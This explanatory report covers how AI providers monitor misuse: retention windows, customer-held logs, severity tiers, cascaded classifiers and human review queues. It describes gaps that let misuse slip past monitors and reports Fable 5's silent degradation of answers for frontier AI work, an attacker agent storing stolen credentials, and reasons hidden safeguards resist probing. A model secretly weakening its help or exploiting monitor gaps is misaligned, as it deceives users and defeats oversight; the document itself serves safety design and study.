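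A single request often looks innocent. Someone who steals a company's access key may send requests that look like routine IT work, and the theft shows up only when a monitor compares them with the company's usual requests. The most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, so a system that checks each interaction and immediately discards it will miss the pattern. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

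That example comes from Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026, whose cases all involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The retention rule doesn't cover those models, so the rule is based partly on an expectation that people will misuse stronger models in similar ways.

The choice of 30 days is also hard to assess. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argues for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" but not for 30 days specifically. If an attacker takes five steps eight days apart, the attack spans 32 days, so 30 days of retained text never contains all five steps, and seven days of text contains at most one.

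Thirty days is also less than a tenth of the contractor gap, so if Anthropic had kept those transcripts for only 30 days, its search would have missed most of that period.

### Moving the text to the customer's cloud

Many regulated customers understood the argument for retention but still found it difficult to use the models. If Anthropic stored their text, they had to update their contracts and tell their own customers that another vendor had access to sensitive data. Some also worked under rules about who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers didn't qualify.

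In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz quotes a company report in which Anthropic predicted that the policy would be unpopular and described it as a real risk to the business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

In September 2026, the company announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers. The text stays in the customer's cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems scan a rolling window of the text for signs of stolen credentials and for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological or offensive cyber capabilities. Flags go to the customer's staff, and no one at Anthropic has to read the conversations.

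The public beta opened on 23 November. Customers still have to keep the text for 30 days. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, would do "occasional 15-minute scans".

When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, this contains details such as the category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or answers. The customer's security team looks up the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, which receives an alert and other metadata but can't open the text.

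This greatly improves confidentiality for a bank or a law firm, because the people who read a flagged conversation already have permission to see the material, and an intruder at Anthropic would find no stored copy.

But Anthropic can no longer check a flag itself. If Ruth had been asking about court papers at work, her employer's security team would have to recognise the false positive and say so. If the misuse were real, the culprit might be on that team, or the employer might not want outsiders to know.

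Patterns that span several customers could also be harder to recognise. If ten of the 50 targeted organisations used the service, each would have its own transcripts and Safety Case. Anthropic would receive ten alerts and have to work out from metadata alone whether they were connected.

An outside auditor would need the customer's permission to see the text, and perhaps help from other companies. On Amazon Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud provider operates the safeguards, and all the data stays in its environment. If a customer's storage stopped receiving transcripts, a scan would find no misuse whether or not any had occurred, as in the contractor gap. As a partial remedy, the customer could keep the text while the provider kept a count of the transcripts and the latest hash from a chain. The provider could then detect a missing transcript without being able to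 read the others.

The rollout is still partial. The September announcement promised support for Microsoft Foundry and for storage on Microsoft's cloud. When the beta opened, Foundry support was still to come, and the storage options were Amazon's and Google's clouds. Help Net Security reports that eligible organisations will receive instructions on how to start.

Anthropic had promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. Its own argument about patterns across sessions implies that its monitoring of those customers was weaker in those months.

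### What OpenAI keeps

Under OpenAI's standard terms for businesses that use its API, 30 days is normally the maximum time it keeps abuse-monitoring logs. These logs can include a customer's text, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI busca detectar riesgos entre sesiones sin exponer el contenido empresarial* (2026). Customers need approval for zero data retention, some features don't support it, and OpenAI reserves the right to exclude particular models. Even with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material.

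In August 2026, while Anthropic still required retention, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing. Like Anthropic's later design, it looks for patterns across related interactions while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the text on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys only the customer has. The customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI sees only its category and severity.

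OpenAI can use that limited signal to decide whether to act against the customer, so it could restrict an account without anyone at the company reading what the account's users wrote. A customer who wants to appeal can share the relevant text.

| | Who holds the text | For how long | What the provider's staff can see | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, default for Fable and Mythos | Anthropic | At least 30 days | Text, for safety review | In force since June |
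| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer | 30 days | Alerts and metadata | Public beta |
| OpenAI, standard API terms | OpenAI | Normally up to 30 days | Text in abuse-monitoring logs | In force |
| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | Customer, or OpenAI with the customer's keys | Not stated in the August preview | Alert category and severity | Small group of companies |

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September but had given no date for a wider launch by late November, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

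Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says zero data retention moves the work of investigating to the customer. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he calls OpenAI's design entirely feasible but hard to verify.

One possible answer to the verification problem is remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware produces a signed statement of exactly which software it is running. An auditor can check whether this matches a version that an independent expert has inspected. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses this technique among others and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Each update changes the software, so the expert has to inspect it again.

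With attestation, an auditor could confirm that the approved monitor was running, but not that every request had reached it. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, for example, a genuine classifier could have been running while 400,000 exchanges a day bypassed it.

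## What must the system do at each severity level?

Ruth's company rated the blocked answer "high", and that rating should decide what the system does next. For each severity level, the company can set a forced safe path, which is a response fixed in advance that the model can't override.

### Rating the harm

Microsoft's severity scale runs from safe to high, and Google's filters score severity separately from the probability of harm. In Google's example, an answer has a probability of 0.95 and a severity of 0.43. A reviewer who saw only the probability might treat the answer as one of the worst of the day, but the severity alone wouldn't show how sure the filter was.

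Both scales rate the content, so a business that also cares about who is asking, or what they asked last week, has to add that itself. Suppose Ruth's company starts with the kind of harm: level 1 for an insult, level 2 for a threat to one person and level 3 for an attack on many people. It then adds a level for each of these that applies, up to a maximum of 4:

- The text contains details that would help someone cause the harm.
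- The harm seems imminent.
- The user is under 18.
- The user has confirmed violations on record.

Ruth's first message was a vague threat to one person, so it stays at level 2. The answer also starts at level 2, but it gives the time the man leaves home, which raises it to level 3 ("high").

OpenAI's recent rules for ChatGPT consider similar factors. For example, its limits on discussing past mass attacks, announced in October 2026, depend partly on the amount of detail. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct an attack, including which weapons the attacker used and how they got them, even if the information is available elsewhere online. People can still ask how an attack affected victims and communities.

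Those limits apply to everyone, but for teenagers OpenAI is also restricting practical information about weapons and security systems "even when there's no sign of violent intent", according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. Constantin reports that OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as their behaviour and moves those it thinks are under 18 into a teen version of ChatGPT. An adult moved there by mistake can confirm their age through an outside verification company.

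OpenAI's test for notifying the police requires a risk that is both imminent and credible. An imminent threat is more severe because there is less time to prevent it. A credible threat is more likely to be real, so credibility has more to do with confidence than with severity.

A user's history is harder to use fairly. OpenAI says ChatGPT will respond more conservatively when recent chats show warning signs of possible violence. Its announcement doesn't define those signs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

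Counting flags alone would penalise people for using the assistant a lot. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless exchanges, and the errors are independent, about 88 per cent of people with 1,000 harmless exchanges will have at least three flags. Ruth's company therefore counts only confirmed violations.

Severity can also vary within a single category of harm. OpenAI's (2026) model card for its classifier of child sexual abuse images has a section on additional internal signals for severe subcategories.

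The system should not act on severity multiplied by confidence, because cases that need different responses can have the same result. A crude insult (level 1) with a confidence score of 0.96 and a possible school attack (level 4) with a confidence score of 0.24 would both come out at 0.96. The system can let the insult through, but it needs to check the possible attack immediately.

### A response for each level

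Until now, Ruth's company has used one pair of thresholds, 0.50 to flag and 0.80 to block. Suppose it replaces them with this table:

| Severity | Example | Score needed | Forced safe path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low | A crude insult | 0.50 | Log only |
| 2, medium | A vague threat against a neighbour | 0.70 | Limited answer or support resources |
| 3, high | The time a threatened man leaves home | 0.80 | Block or fallback |
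| 4, critical | A plan to attack a school tomorrow | 0.20 to hold the answer, 0.90 for the full path | End the chat, suspend the account and escalate |

If a level 2 or level 3 item scores at least 0.50 but less than its level requires, the system only logs it. The outcome for Ruth would therefore have been the same. The system would have logged her first message, which scored 0.62 at level 2, and blocked the level 3 answer, which scored 0.86.

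A limited answer gives general information and leaves out the part that could help someone cause harm. Support resources include crisis lines and services for people who worry about their own behaviour.

The table is designed for cases where a user may harm others, and some of its actions would be dangerous for a user who is suicidal. Such a case may be critical, but ending the chat and suspending the account could cut the person off when they most need help. For self-harm, the level 4 path should keep the chat open, show a crisis line and escalate.

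A forced safe path also works only if the system recognises the situation. In October 2026, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT had missed more than a quarter of the cases where its testers thought a crisis referral was warranted. OpenAI replied that the tests didn't accurately reflect how its teen safeguards work in practice, according to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning*.

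### Two cases

Omar, a drama teacher, has been asking the assistant at Ruth's company about costumes and lighting. He then writes, "Everything is set for noon on Friday. Nobody in that school will ever forget it." The severity is critical, because an attack on a school starts at level 3 and the date adds a level. But the classifier's input includes the earlier messages, and its score is only 0.35.

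A score of 0.35 is enough to hold the assistant's answer but not to suspend Omar's account. A slower, more accurate model reads the whole conversation, finds a script for a musical and releases the answer after 20 seconds. If it had found a plan for an attack and given a score of 0.93, the system would have ended the chat, suspended the account and put the case at the front of the queue for human review. Under the company's old thresholds, the original score wouldn't have produced a record.

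If Lena asks for a rude toast for her brother's fortieth birthday, the harassment classifier may correctly identify the result as insulting and give it a score of 0.97. But the severity is level 1, so the system logs the event and gives Lena the toast, as it would even if the score were 1.00.

### Why each action needs its own threshold

The scores in the table depend on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the content is truly harmful, *M* the harm that an action would prevent if it is, and *F* the cost of taking the action if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means:

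*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Holding Omar's answer for 20 seconds inconveniences him little and could prevent a great deal of harm. If *F* is 1 and *M* is 99, the system should hold the answer whenever the chance of a real plan is above 1 per cent.

Wrongly suspending him for a day is much more harmful, so *F* might be 40. The suspension also prevents less additional harm, because the system is already holding the answer, so *M* might be 10. The chance of a real plan would have to be above 80 per cent to justify the suspension.

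A classifier's score usually differs from the real chance of harm. In the earlier example of 100,000 exchanges, only about 24 per cent of those that scored above the threshold were harmful. The company has to check reviewed cases to find out how often items with a given score are harmful. The table would fit these costs if about 1 per cent of critical items scoring around 0.20 turned out to be real, and about 80 per cent of those scoring around 0.90.

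### When two rules conflict

More than one rule can apply to the same message. Suppose a hunting shop has configured its assistant to answer questions about gun safes. A 16-year-old writes that he wants to hurt himself and asks how to open his father's gun safe. A weapons rule requires a block, and a self-harm rule requires giving him a crisis line and keeping the chat open.

The system can follow both safety rules by withholding the instructions, showing the crisis line and letting him keep talking. It should ignore the shop's setting, because no customer should be able to turn off protection in a case this serious.

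Some rules conflict, such as when one would end the chat and another would keep it open, so the company needs to decide in advance which rules take priority. A sensible order would put legal duties first, then immediate danger to life, then the strictest remaining rule, and customers' preferences last. In the boy's case, the chat would stay open because of the immediate danger to life, even if he had also broken a rule that normally ends it.

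*Building towards age prediction* (2025) gives part of OpenAI's order of priorities, placing teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these principles conflict. On Microsoft's platform, an agent's controls replace the underlying model's controls, even when the agent's are weaker. This rule is predictable, but a customer can lose a protection without noticing.

### When the classifier doesn't answer in time

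When a classifier is too slow or stops working, the system has no score. A fail-open system then lets the content through, and a fail-closed system blocks it.

Ruth's company handles a million requests a day. Suppose the classifier times out on one in 1,000, and one in 500 of those is harmful, as in the earlier example. The day's 1,000 time-outs would include two harmful requests. A fail-open system would let both through unchecked, while a fail-closed system would stop them but also block 998 harmless requests. If the classifier went down completely, failing closed would make the assistant unavailable to everyone.

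The system can't determine the severity of content it hasn't checked, so it can't fail closed only for severe content. It has to rely on information it already has. It could fail closed when an agent is about to delete files or send money, when the account belongs to a teenager, or when the model is unusually capable in biology, and fail open for most other chats. It could also try a faster back-up classifier before doing either.

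The system should record every time-out as a safety event with an empty score, because a score of zero would look like a clean result. If the system fails open, these records let the company check those exchanges later, which matters because requests that time out may not be typical.

A fail-closed default can have more influence than the classifier it is meant to back up. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) examines BARBICAN, a gateway developed in the authors' own research group that checks for prompt injections between an assistant and its tools. Its early stages handle the clearer cases and send borderline inputs to a classifier. With human review turned off, the gateway blocks anything still unresolved.

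In a test of 25,000 prompts, 7,453 were borderline. The classifier labeled 1,342 of these benign, but the gateway released only 12 of them because a benign label had to meet further conditions. Even if the classifier had labeled every borderline prompt benign, the gateway would have released at most 152, all of them attacks. Replacing the classifier with a much stronger one barely changed the results.

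A company with a similar design could therefore spend a lot on a better classifier and gain almost nothing. It can test this by changing every classifier verdict to "benign" in a test environment and counting how many outcomes change.

The default blocked few harmless inputs at this stage because almost all the inputs that reached the classifier from earlier stages were attacks. But half the prompts in the benchmark were attacks. Attacks are much rarer in ordinary traffic, so more of the borderline inputs could be harmless, and the same default could block many of them.

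### Falling back to a weaker model

At level 3, Ruth's company can either block the request or send it to a fallback model. At launch, Claude's apps passed Fable 5's blocked biology and cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

Falling back to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from abilities that the weaker model lacks. Fable 5 is based on Claude Mythos, which Anthropic kept from general release in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking. Without safeguards, Fable 5 would have the same hacking abilities, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

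A fallback also makes mistaken blocks less damaging, so the company can use a lower threshold. Suppose a missed harmful request does 40 units of damage and a mistaken block does 10. By the formula above, the system should block when the chance that a request is harmful is above 20 per cent. If the user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, a mistaken block might do only 2 units of damage, and the threshold falls to about 5 per cent.

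This may help explain why Anthropic accepted such broad filters at launch. The day after Fable 5's release, a reporter for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and triggered a fallback. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 was answering the question normally.

The harm from a mistaken fallback depends on the task. Opus 4.8 can explain what a protein is, but a scientist who needs Fable 5 for a difficult analysis may find the weaker model's answer useless.

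In Ruth's case, falling back to a weaker model would be pointless because it could find out when the man leaves home just as easily, so the company has to block the answer. Someone in distress may need a more careful model, which isn't necessarily a less capable one. In late 2025, OpenAI said it was routing sensitive chats to safer versions of its models, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*.

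### Ending chats about violence

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when someone seemed to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If ChatGPT ends several of a user's chats for this reason, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. If OpenAI finds that an account has broken its rules on violence, it bans the account.

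OpenAI said the new safeguards would begin rolling out within weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. In November, an OpenAI help page on warnings and suspensions linked to a separate guide for people whose chats had ended or whose accounts had been suspended over concerns about violence. This suggests at least part of the plan is now in use.

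A test for fixation on violence is broader than a test for requests for help with an attack. It could flag a crime novelist or a historian of war, who might write about little else for weeks. OpenAI's help page says that discussing a sensitive topic doesn't by itself lead to permanent account closure, but this assurance doesn't cover ended chats or temporary suspensions.

Ending a chat can also have a downside when the classifier is right. If someone is thinking about hurting a colleague, the assistant loses the chance to calm them down or encourage them to get help. OpenAI says it is working with experts in mental health and violence prevention on ways to intervene earlier. Bot Mutiny notes that the October announcement gave no figures for how many chats ChatGPT had ended or how many accounts OpenAI had paused.

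### Requests for child sexual abuse material

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a more detailed sequence for people who ask ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material. It announced the change in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Press reports on the announcement and on OpenAI's help page describe these steps:

1. ChatGPT stops the conversation and shows a warning that sexualising children causes harm, even if the material is AI-generated. It also directs the person to specialist support.
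2. The user can't continue the conversation. If they were signed in, the chat disappears from their history and they can't reopen it.
3. OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account. The user is then signed out, and acknowledging the warning doesn't restore access.
4. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, permanent closure of the account and a report to the authorities.

The reports differ on the third step. Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, describes a 24-hour pause whenever ChatGPT flags this behaviour. Business Today, which relies on the help page, says that OpenAI suspends accounts only in some cases and doesn't specify a standard 24-hour period. The user receives an email giving the reason for the suspension and its length.

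According to Infobae's *ChatGPT suspenderá por 24 horas a quien busque material de abuso sexual* (2026), the announcement says ChatGPT will delete the conversation, but the help page says it hides the chat from the user's history. Hiding the chat would be a quarantine, and OpenAI could still have the text if the user appealed or investigators asked for it.

The sequence covers personal accounts in ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes, on the web and in the mobile apps. People who aren't signed in may also see the warnings, which can vary by country. The measures don't yet apply to Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces, voice mode, the Codex coding agent or the desktop apps.

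The ban on this material applies everywhere, and OpenAI has other safeguards to stop its models from responding. But the same request could lead to a warning and suspension on a phone and only a refusal in the desktop app. Someone who isn't signed in has no account to suspend, so the later steps may not apply to them.

OpenAI's earlier policy was stricter. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company said it reported all instances of child sexual abuse material, including uploads and requests, to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and immediately banned the accounts. It is unclear how this fits with a sequence that starts with a warning. OpenAI may now reserve immediate bans for uploads and the clearest requests, or it may have decided that a warning works better for some people.

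Some outside evidence supports the warnings. Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages, and OpenAI consulted child-protection groups, including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. According to Infobae, the foundation's Frances Frost said that its Stop It Now helpline already gets frequent calls from people referred by an AI chatbot. These calls show that some people follow a chatbot's referral, but not how many ignore it.

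A suspended user can appeal through a link in the email, but access doesn't return automatically while OpenAI considers the appeal. If a suspension lasts 24 hours and the appeal takes longer, winning it won't restore access any sooner. A successful appeal could still help, because an uncorrected mistake might count as a first violation and make the next suspension longer.

### The dispute over silent safeguards

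OpenAI uses warnings to tell people that a safeguard has acted. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that would "not be visible to the user", according to page 13 of the model's system card, a document of safety disclosures. Under this safeguard, Fable 5 would give less effective help with requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced AI models.

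Accounts of the method differ. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, describes a silent switch to a less capable model. Understanding AI describes a plan to subtly degrade the answers. The difference would have mattered to developers, who might have detected a switch by logging which model answered, but couldn't have detected deliberately worse answers from Fable 5 that way.

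Anthropic restricted this kind of work for two reasons. Its terms prohibit customers from using its models to build competing AI systems, which it called a standard rule in the industry. It also wanted to protect the lead that the US and its allies have in advanced chips and the software that runs them. An adversary could, for example, use Claude to optimise its own chips.

Anthropic's reasons for secrecy were more practical. It wanted to release Fable 5 quickly and safely, and a visible safeguard takes time to get right because it has to withstand people probing it. In a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Anthropic said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner "with very few false positives".

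The policy drew immediate criticism. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling" and wrote that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me" is misaligned. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "shockingly hostile". Critics worried that academics couldn't test the model properly or use it for research in the public interest. For example, a researcher who measured Fable 5's ability to improve AI systems might have published a score that reflected the safeguard instead of the model.

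Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if the goal was to slow down self-improving AI, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work while everyone else kept access. He believed this would keep the frontier from advancing.

Anthropic ended the secrecy late on 10 June, the day after the launch. It said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for biology and cybersecurity, and that developers would receive a reason for the refusal. It apologised and said it had made the wrong trade-off. It kept the restriction, which it said didn't affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the category altogether.

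Anthropic's argument about probing is somewhat persuasive. When a block is visible, someone trying to get around it knows the attempt failed and can try something else. If the only sign is a slightly worse answer, they may not realise it failed.

A hidden safeguard also misleads people whom the system flags by mistake, so it can waste more of their time than a visible one even if it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a visible safeguard wrongly affects 50 of every 10,000 harmless requests, and a narrower hidden one affects only five. People who see the visible safeguard's notice lose a minute each because they switch to another model, for a total of 50 minutes. People affected by the hidden one lose an eight-hour day each because they assume the fault is in their own code, for a total of 40 hours.

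Anthropic gave no figure for its "very few" false positives, and outsiders would have struggled to check the claim. People who didn't know they had received a weaker answer would have had no reason to complain, so the company would also have lost one of its best ways to find mistakes.

A company can tell users that it has blocked something without fully explaining how. Anthropic now gives the category of a block but not the score or the threshold. A company can also respond to probing by watching for repeated attempts from the same account. OpenAI's account warnings cover attempts to bypass its safeguards, and its *Usage policies* (2026) say that people who circumvent those safeguards may lose access.

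## How does a flagged conversation reach a human reviewer?

A slower, more accurate model checked the whole conversation and cleared it before anyone at Ruth's company could read Omar's message about noon on Friday. A company with millions of users can't have people read everything a classifier flags, so it usually needs at least one more automated check between the flag and the reviewer.

### A cheap check, then a costlier one

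*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes a cascade, a series of checks in which each one filters what reaches the next. In one version, a small model reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10 per cent of traffic, to a larger model. Only the larger model, which is more accurate but costs about three times as much to run, can block anything.

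This means the small model can raise many false alarms without much harm. If it wrongly flags a student's chemistry homework, the student notices nothing and the company runs one extra check. So the researchers could set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from their internal red-teaming.

The small model's misses are more serious, because those exchanges never reach the larger model. Suppose the small model catches 99 per cent of dangerous exchanges, and the larger one catches 96 per cent of those it receives. Together they catch 0.99 × 0.96, or about 95 per cent. False positive rates multiply in the same way. If the small model passes on 10 per cent of harmless exchanges, and the larger one flags 0.5 per cent of those, the cascade flags only 0.05 per cent of harmless exchanges.

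The cascade also uses less compute. If the larger model takes one unit per exchange, the small model takes about a third of a unit on every exchange, and the larger model adds a tenth of a unit on average, for a total of 0.43 units. The small model accounts for about 77 per cent of that total because it reads everything, so the researchers looked for a way to do its job with even less compute.

The final version uses an activation probe, which applies a simple formula to numbers the main model already computed while writing its answer. In an illustration based on Google's Gemma 3 models, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens to keep one odd word from triggering a flag.

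When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55 per cent and the classifier's at 45 per cent. In tests, the combination beat either one alone, probably because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic tried this version in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic but doesn't act on the scores. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025:

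- The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the classifier.
- The whole system flagged 0.05 per cent, or about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe had passed on.
- It cost about an eighth as much to run as the cascade without a probe, and a fortieth as much as the researchers' earlier design, in which a single classifier checked every exchange.

The paper compares the final version's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent that Anthropic reported for the original *Constitutional Classifiers*. The cascade explains only part of that drop. When the researchers ran their own version of the older design with new thresholds, it refused 0.073 per cent of production traffic. The cascade without a probe refused 0.036 per cent, less than the final version. The probe mainly reduced computation and strengthened protection, as testers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt.

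*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, but the first check flags any content about biology rather than attempts to get around the safeguards. It would therefore send every biology student's questions to the second check, which takes more compute and would have to clear them.

Anthropic's cascade ends in a block, which doesn't require anyone to read the conversation. A possible threat against a real person is harder to handle automatically, because the company may need to judge whether the user means it.

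### What reviewers decide

In April 2026, OpenAI described how its human reviewers handle possible violence. They assess whether the activity breaks its rules and whether the user may carry out an act of violence. These assessments can differ because a user may break the rules with a threat that is plainly a joke, or seem dangerous without having asked for anything forbidden.

Reviewers have limited access to user information and work in secure systems under confidentiality rules. After the review, a case can go one of several ways:

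- **Dismissal or lower priority.** The reviewer finds no violation or a low risk.
- **Enforcement.** OpenAI disables the account, and may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.
- **Deeper investigation.** If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, investigators assess the overall risk using structured criteria. OpenAI reserves this for a limited subset of cases.

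Structured criteria give investigators the same points to consider in each case, which should make their decisions more consistent. For an alleged plan, obvious points would be whether the user has named a target, set a time and has the means to carry out the plan. But OpenAI says that a user may never mention these things in a chat and still pose an imminent risk. It therefore keeps its criteria for contacting the police flexible, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

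If Omar's script had been a real plan, his case would have gone on to a deeper investigation.

Cases given lower priority most need a time limit, because they may stay in the queue indefinitely. When a reviewer dismisses a case, someone can later check that decision. OpenAI's description gives no time limits for any stage and no number of reviewers.

OpenAI says that in its work against child sexual exploitation, its internal experts review content only when a classifier flags potential abuse. This protects the privacy of everyone else, but the experts won't see abuse that the classifier misses unless something else, such as a user's report, brings it to the company's attention.

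### How many reviewers a company needs

Suppose an assistant handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Its classifiers flag 95 per cent of the dangerous exchanges and 0.05 per cent of the harmless ones.

They catch 95 of the 100 dangerous exchanges and also flag about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. The queue therefore receives about 5,095 flags a day with a precision of 1.9 per cent, the share of flagged exchanges that are dangerous. If each flag is a separate case and each reviewer can handle 100 cases a day, the company needs 51 reviewers.

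The company needs those 51 reviewers at work every day of the week, so if each works five days, it has to employ at least 72, before holidays and sick leave. Each reviewer sees 100 cases in an eight-hour day, of which about two are dangerous and the rest harmless. That leaves less than five minutes per case, including the time to read the surrounding conversation.

The false-positive rate has by far the largest effect on staffing:

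| Harmless exchanges flagged | Flags a day | Precision | Reviewers needed each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 38,095 | 0.2% | 381 |
| 0.05% | 5,095 | 1.9% | 51 |
| 0.01% | 1,095 | 8.7% | 11 |

Catching the last five dangerous exchanges would add only five cases to the queue, if the company could do it without lowering the threshold.

Another automated check can also help. If a model like the one that cleared Omar keeps 98 per cent of the dangerous flags and dismisses 90 per cent of the harmless ones, about 593 cases remain, which six reviewers can read. The drawback is that about two more dangerous exchanges a day are never seen by a person.

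Grouping flags by account also saves time. A crime novelist might trigger 30 flags in a week, and a reviewer who sees them together only has to work out once that the murders are fictional.

### Which cases reviewers see first

If the company has only 40 reviewers on duty instead of 51, a shortage of roughly a fifth, they read 4,000 cases a day and leave 1,095 unread. If they always take the oldest case first, a case that arrives a month into the shortage waits about eight days, and one that arrives a year into it waits about 100 days.

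The Observer reported that a former OpenAI investigator described a backlog of that length and said the date of one threat had passed before anyone reviewed it. One person's account can't show how common such delays were, but they would be likely if reviewers worked through a long queue without regard to deadlines.

The order of the queue matters even over a single morning. In this invented example, one investigator starts at 9:00 and spends an hour on each of five cases. The last four columns show when the investigator finishes each case under different rules:

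| Case, in order of arrival | Severity | Threatened time | Oldest first | Severity only | Deadline only | Severity, then deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague threat against a neighbour | 2 | None given | 10:00 | 13:00 | 14:00 | 14:00 |
| Attack on a concert | 4 | Next month | 11:00 | 10:00 | 13:00 | 11:00 |
| Ambush outside an office | 3 | 12:30 today | 12:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 |
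| Threat to post humiliating photos | 2 | 10:15 today | 13:00 | 14:00 | 10:00 | 13:00 |
| Attack on a school | 4 | 10:30 today | 14:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 | 10:00 |

If the investigator takes the oldest case first, they reach the school case three and a half hours late. If they sort by severity alone, they are still half an hour late, because the concert case is equally severe and arrived earlier. They are also late if they sort by deadline alone, because they deal with the photos first. They reach the school case in time only if they use the combined rule.

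It does so, but the person in the photos isn't helped in time. One investigator couldn't have saved both people in either order, because each case takes an hour and both deadlines fall before 11:00. The company would have needed a second investigator.

A queue like this depends on accurate dates. If a user writes "tomorrow" on a Tuesday, the software has to store Wednesday's date, or a reviewer who opens the case on Thursday may think the deadline is still a day away. When the user gives no date, the software should record the deadline as unknown, because the user may have one in mind without mentioning it. The software should also re-sort the queue whenever the user sends a new message.

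The combined rule can leave mild cases waiting indefinitely, because more severe ones keep arriving. The company can raise a case's priority as it ages or reserve part of each day for old cases. It should also have someone read a random sample from the back of the queue, since a severe case wrongly rated as mild would end up there.

### Cutting the number of images to review

When OpenAI released its classifier for child sexual abuse images in November 2026, it estimated from an evaluation of user-uploaded images that the classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer images than its existing tool and find about as many abusive ones (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026). OpenAI also said that images flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to contain abuse as those flagged by the existing tool.

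These are the same result expressed in two ways. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, its precision was 10 per cent. A tool that flags 520 images, including the same 100, has a precision of 19 per cent, about twice as high.

This would nearly halve reviewers' work and the number of images they have to look at. The result doesn't show how many abusive images both tools miss. Kumari says it comes from early internal evaluations, and adds that the classifier's risk scores help reviewers decide which images to examine first.

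Three companies that tested the classifier early reported results of their own, but each measured something different:

- At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed that 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags were new abuse material. This is precision, but only for the flags that the classifier was most sure about.
- At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That share depends on the company's rules for bans as well as on the classifier.
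- SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90 per cent of cases involving drawings or animations. This is recall, for one kind of material.

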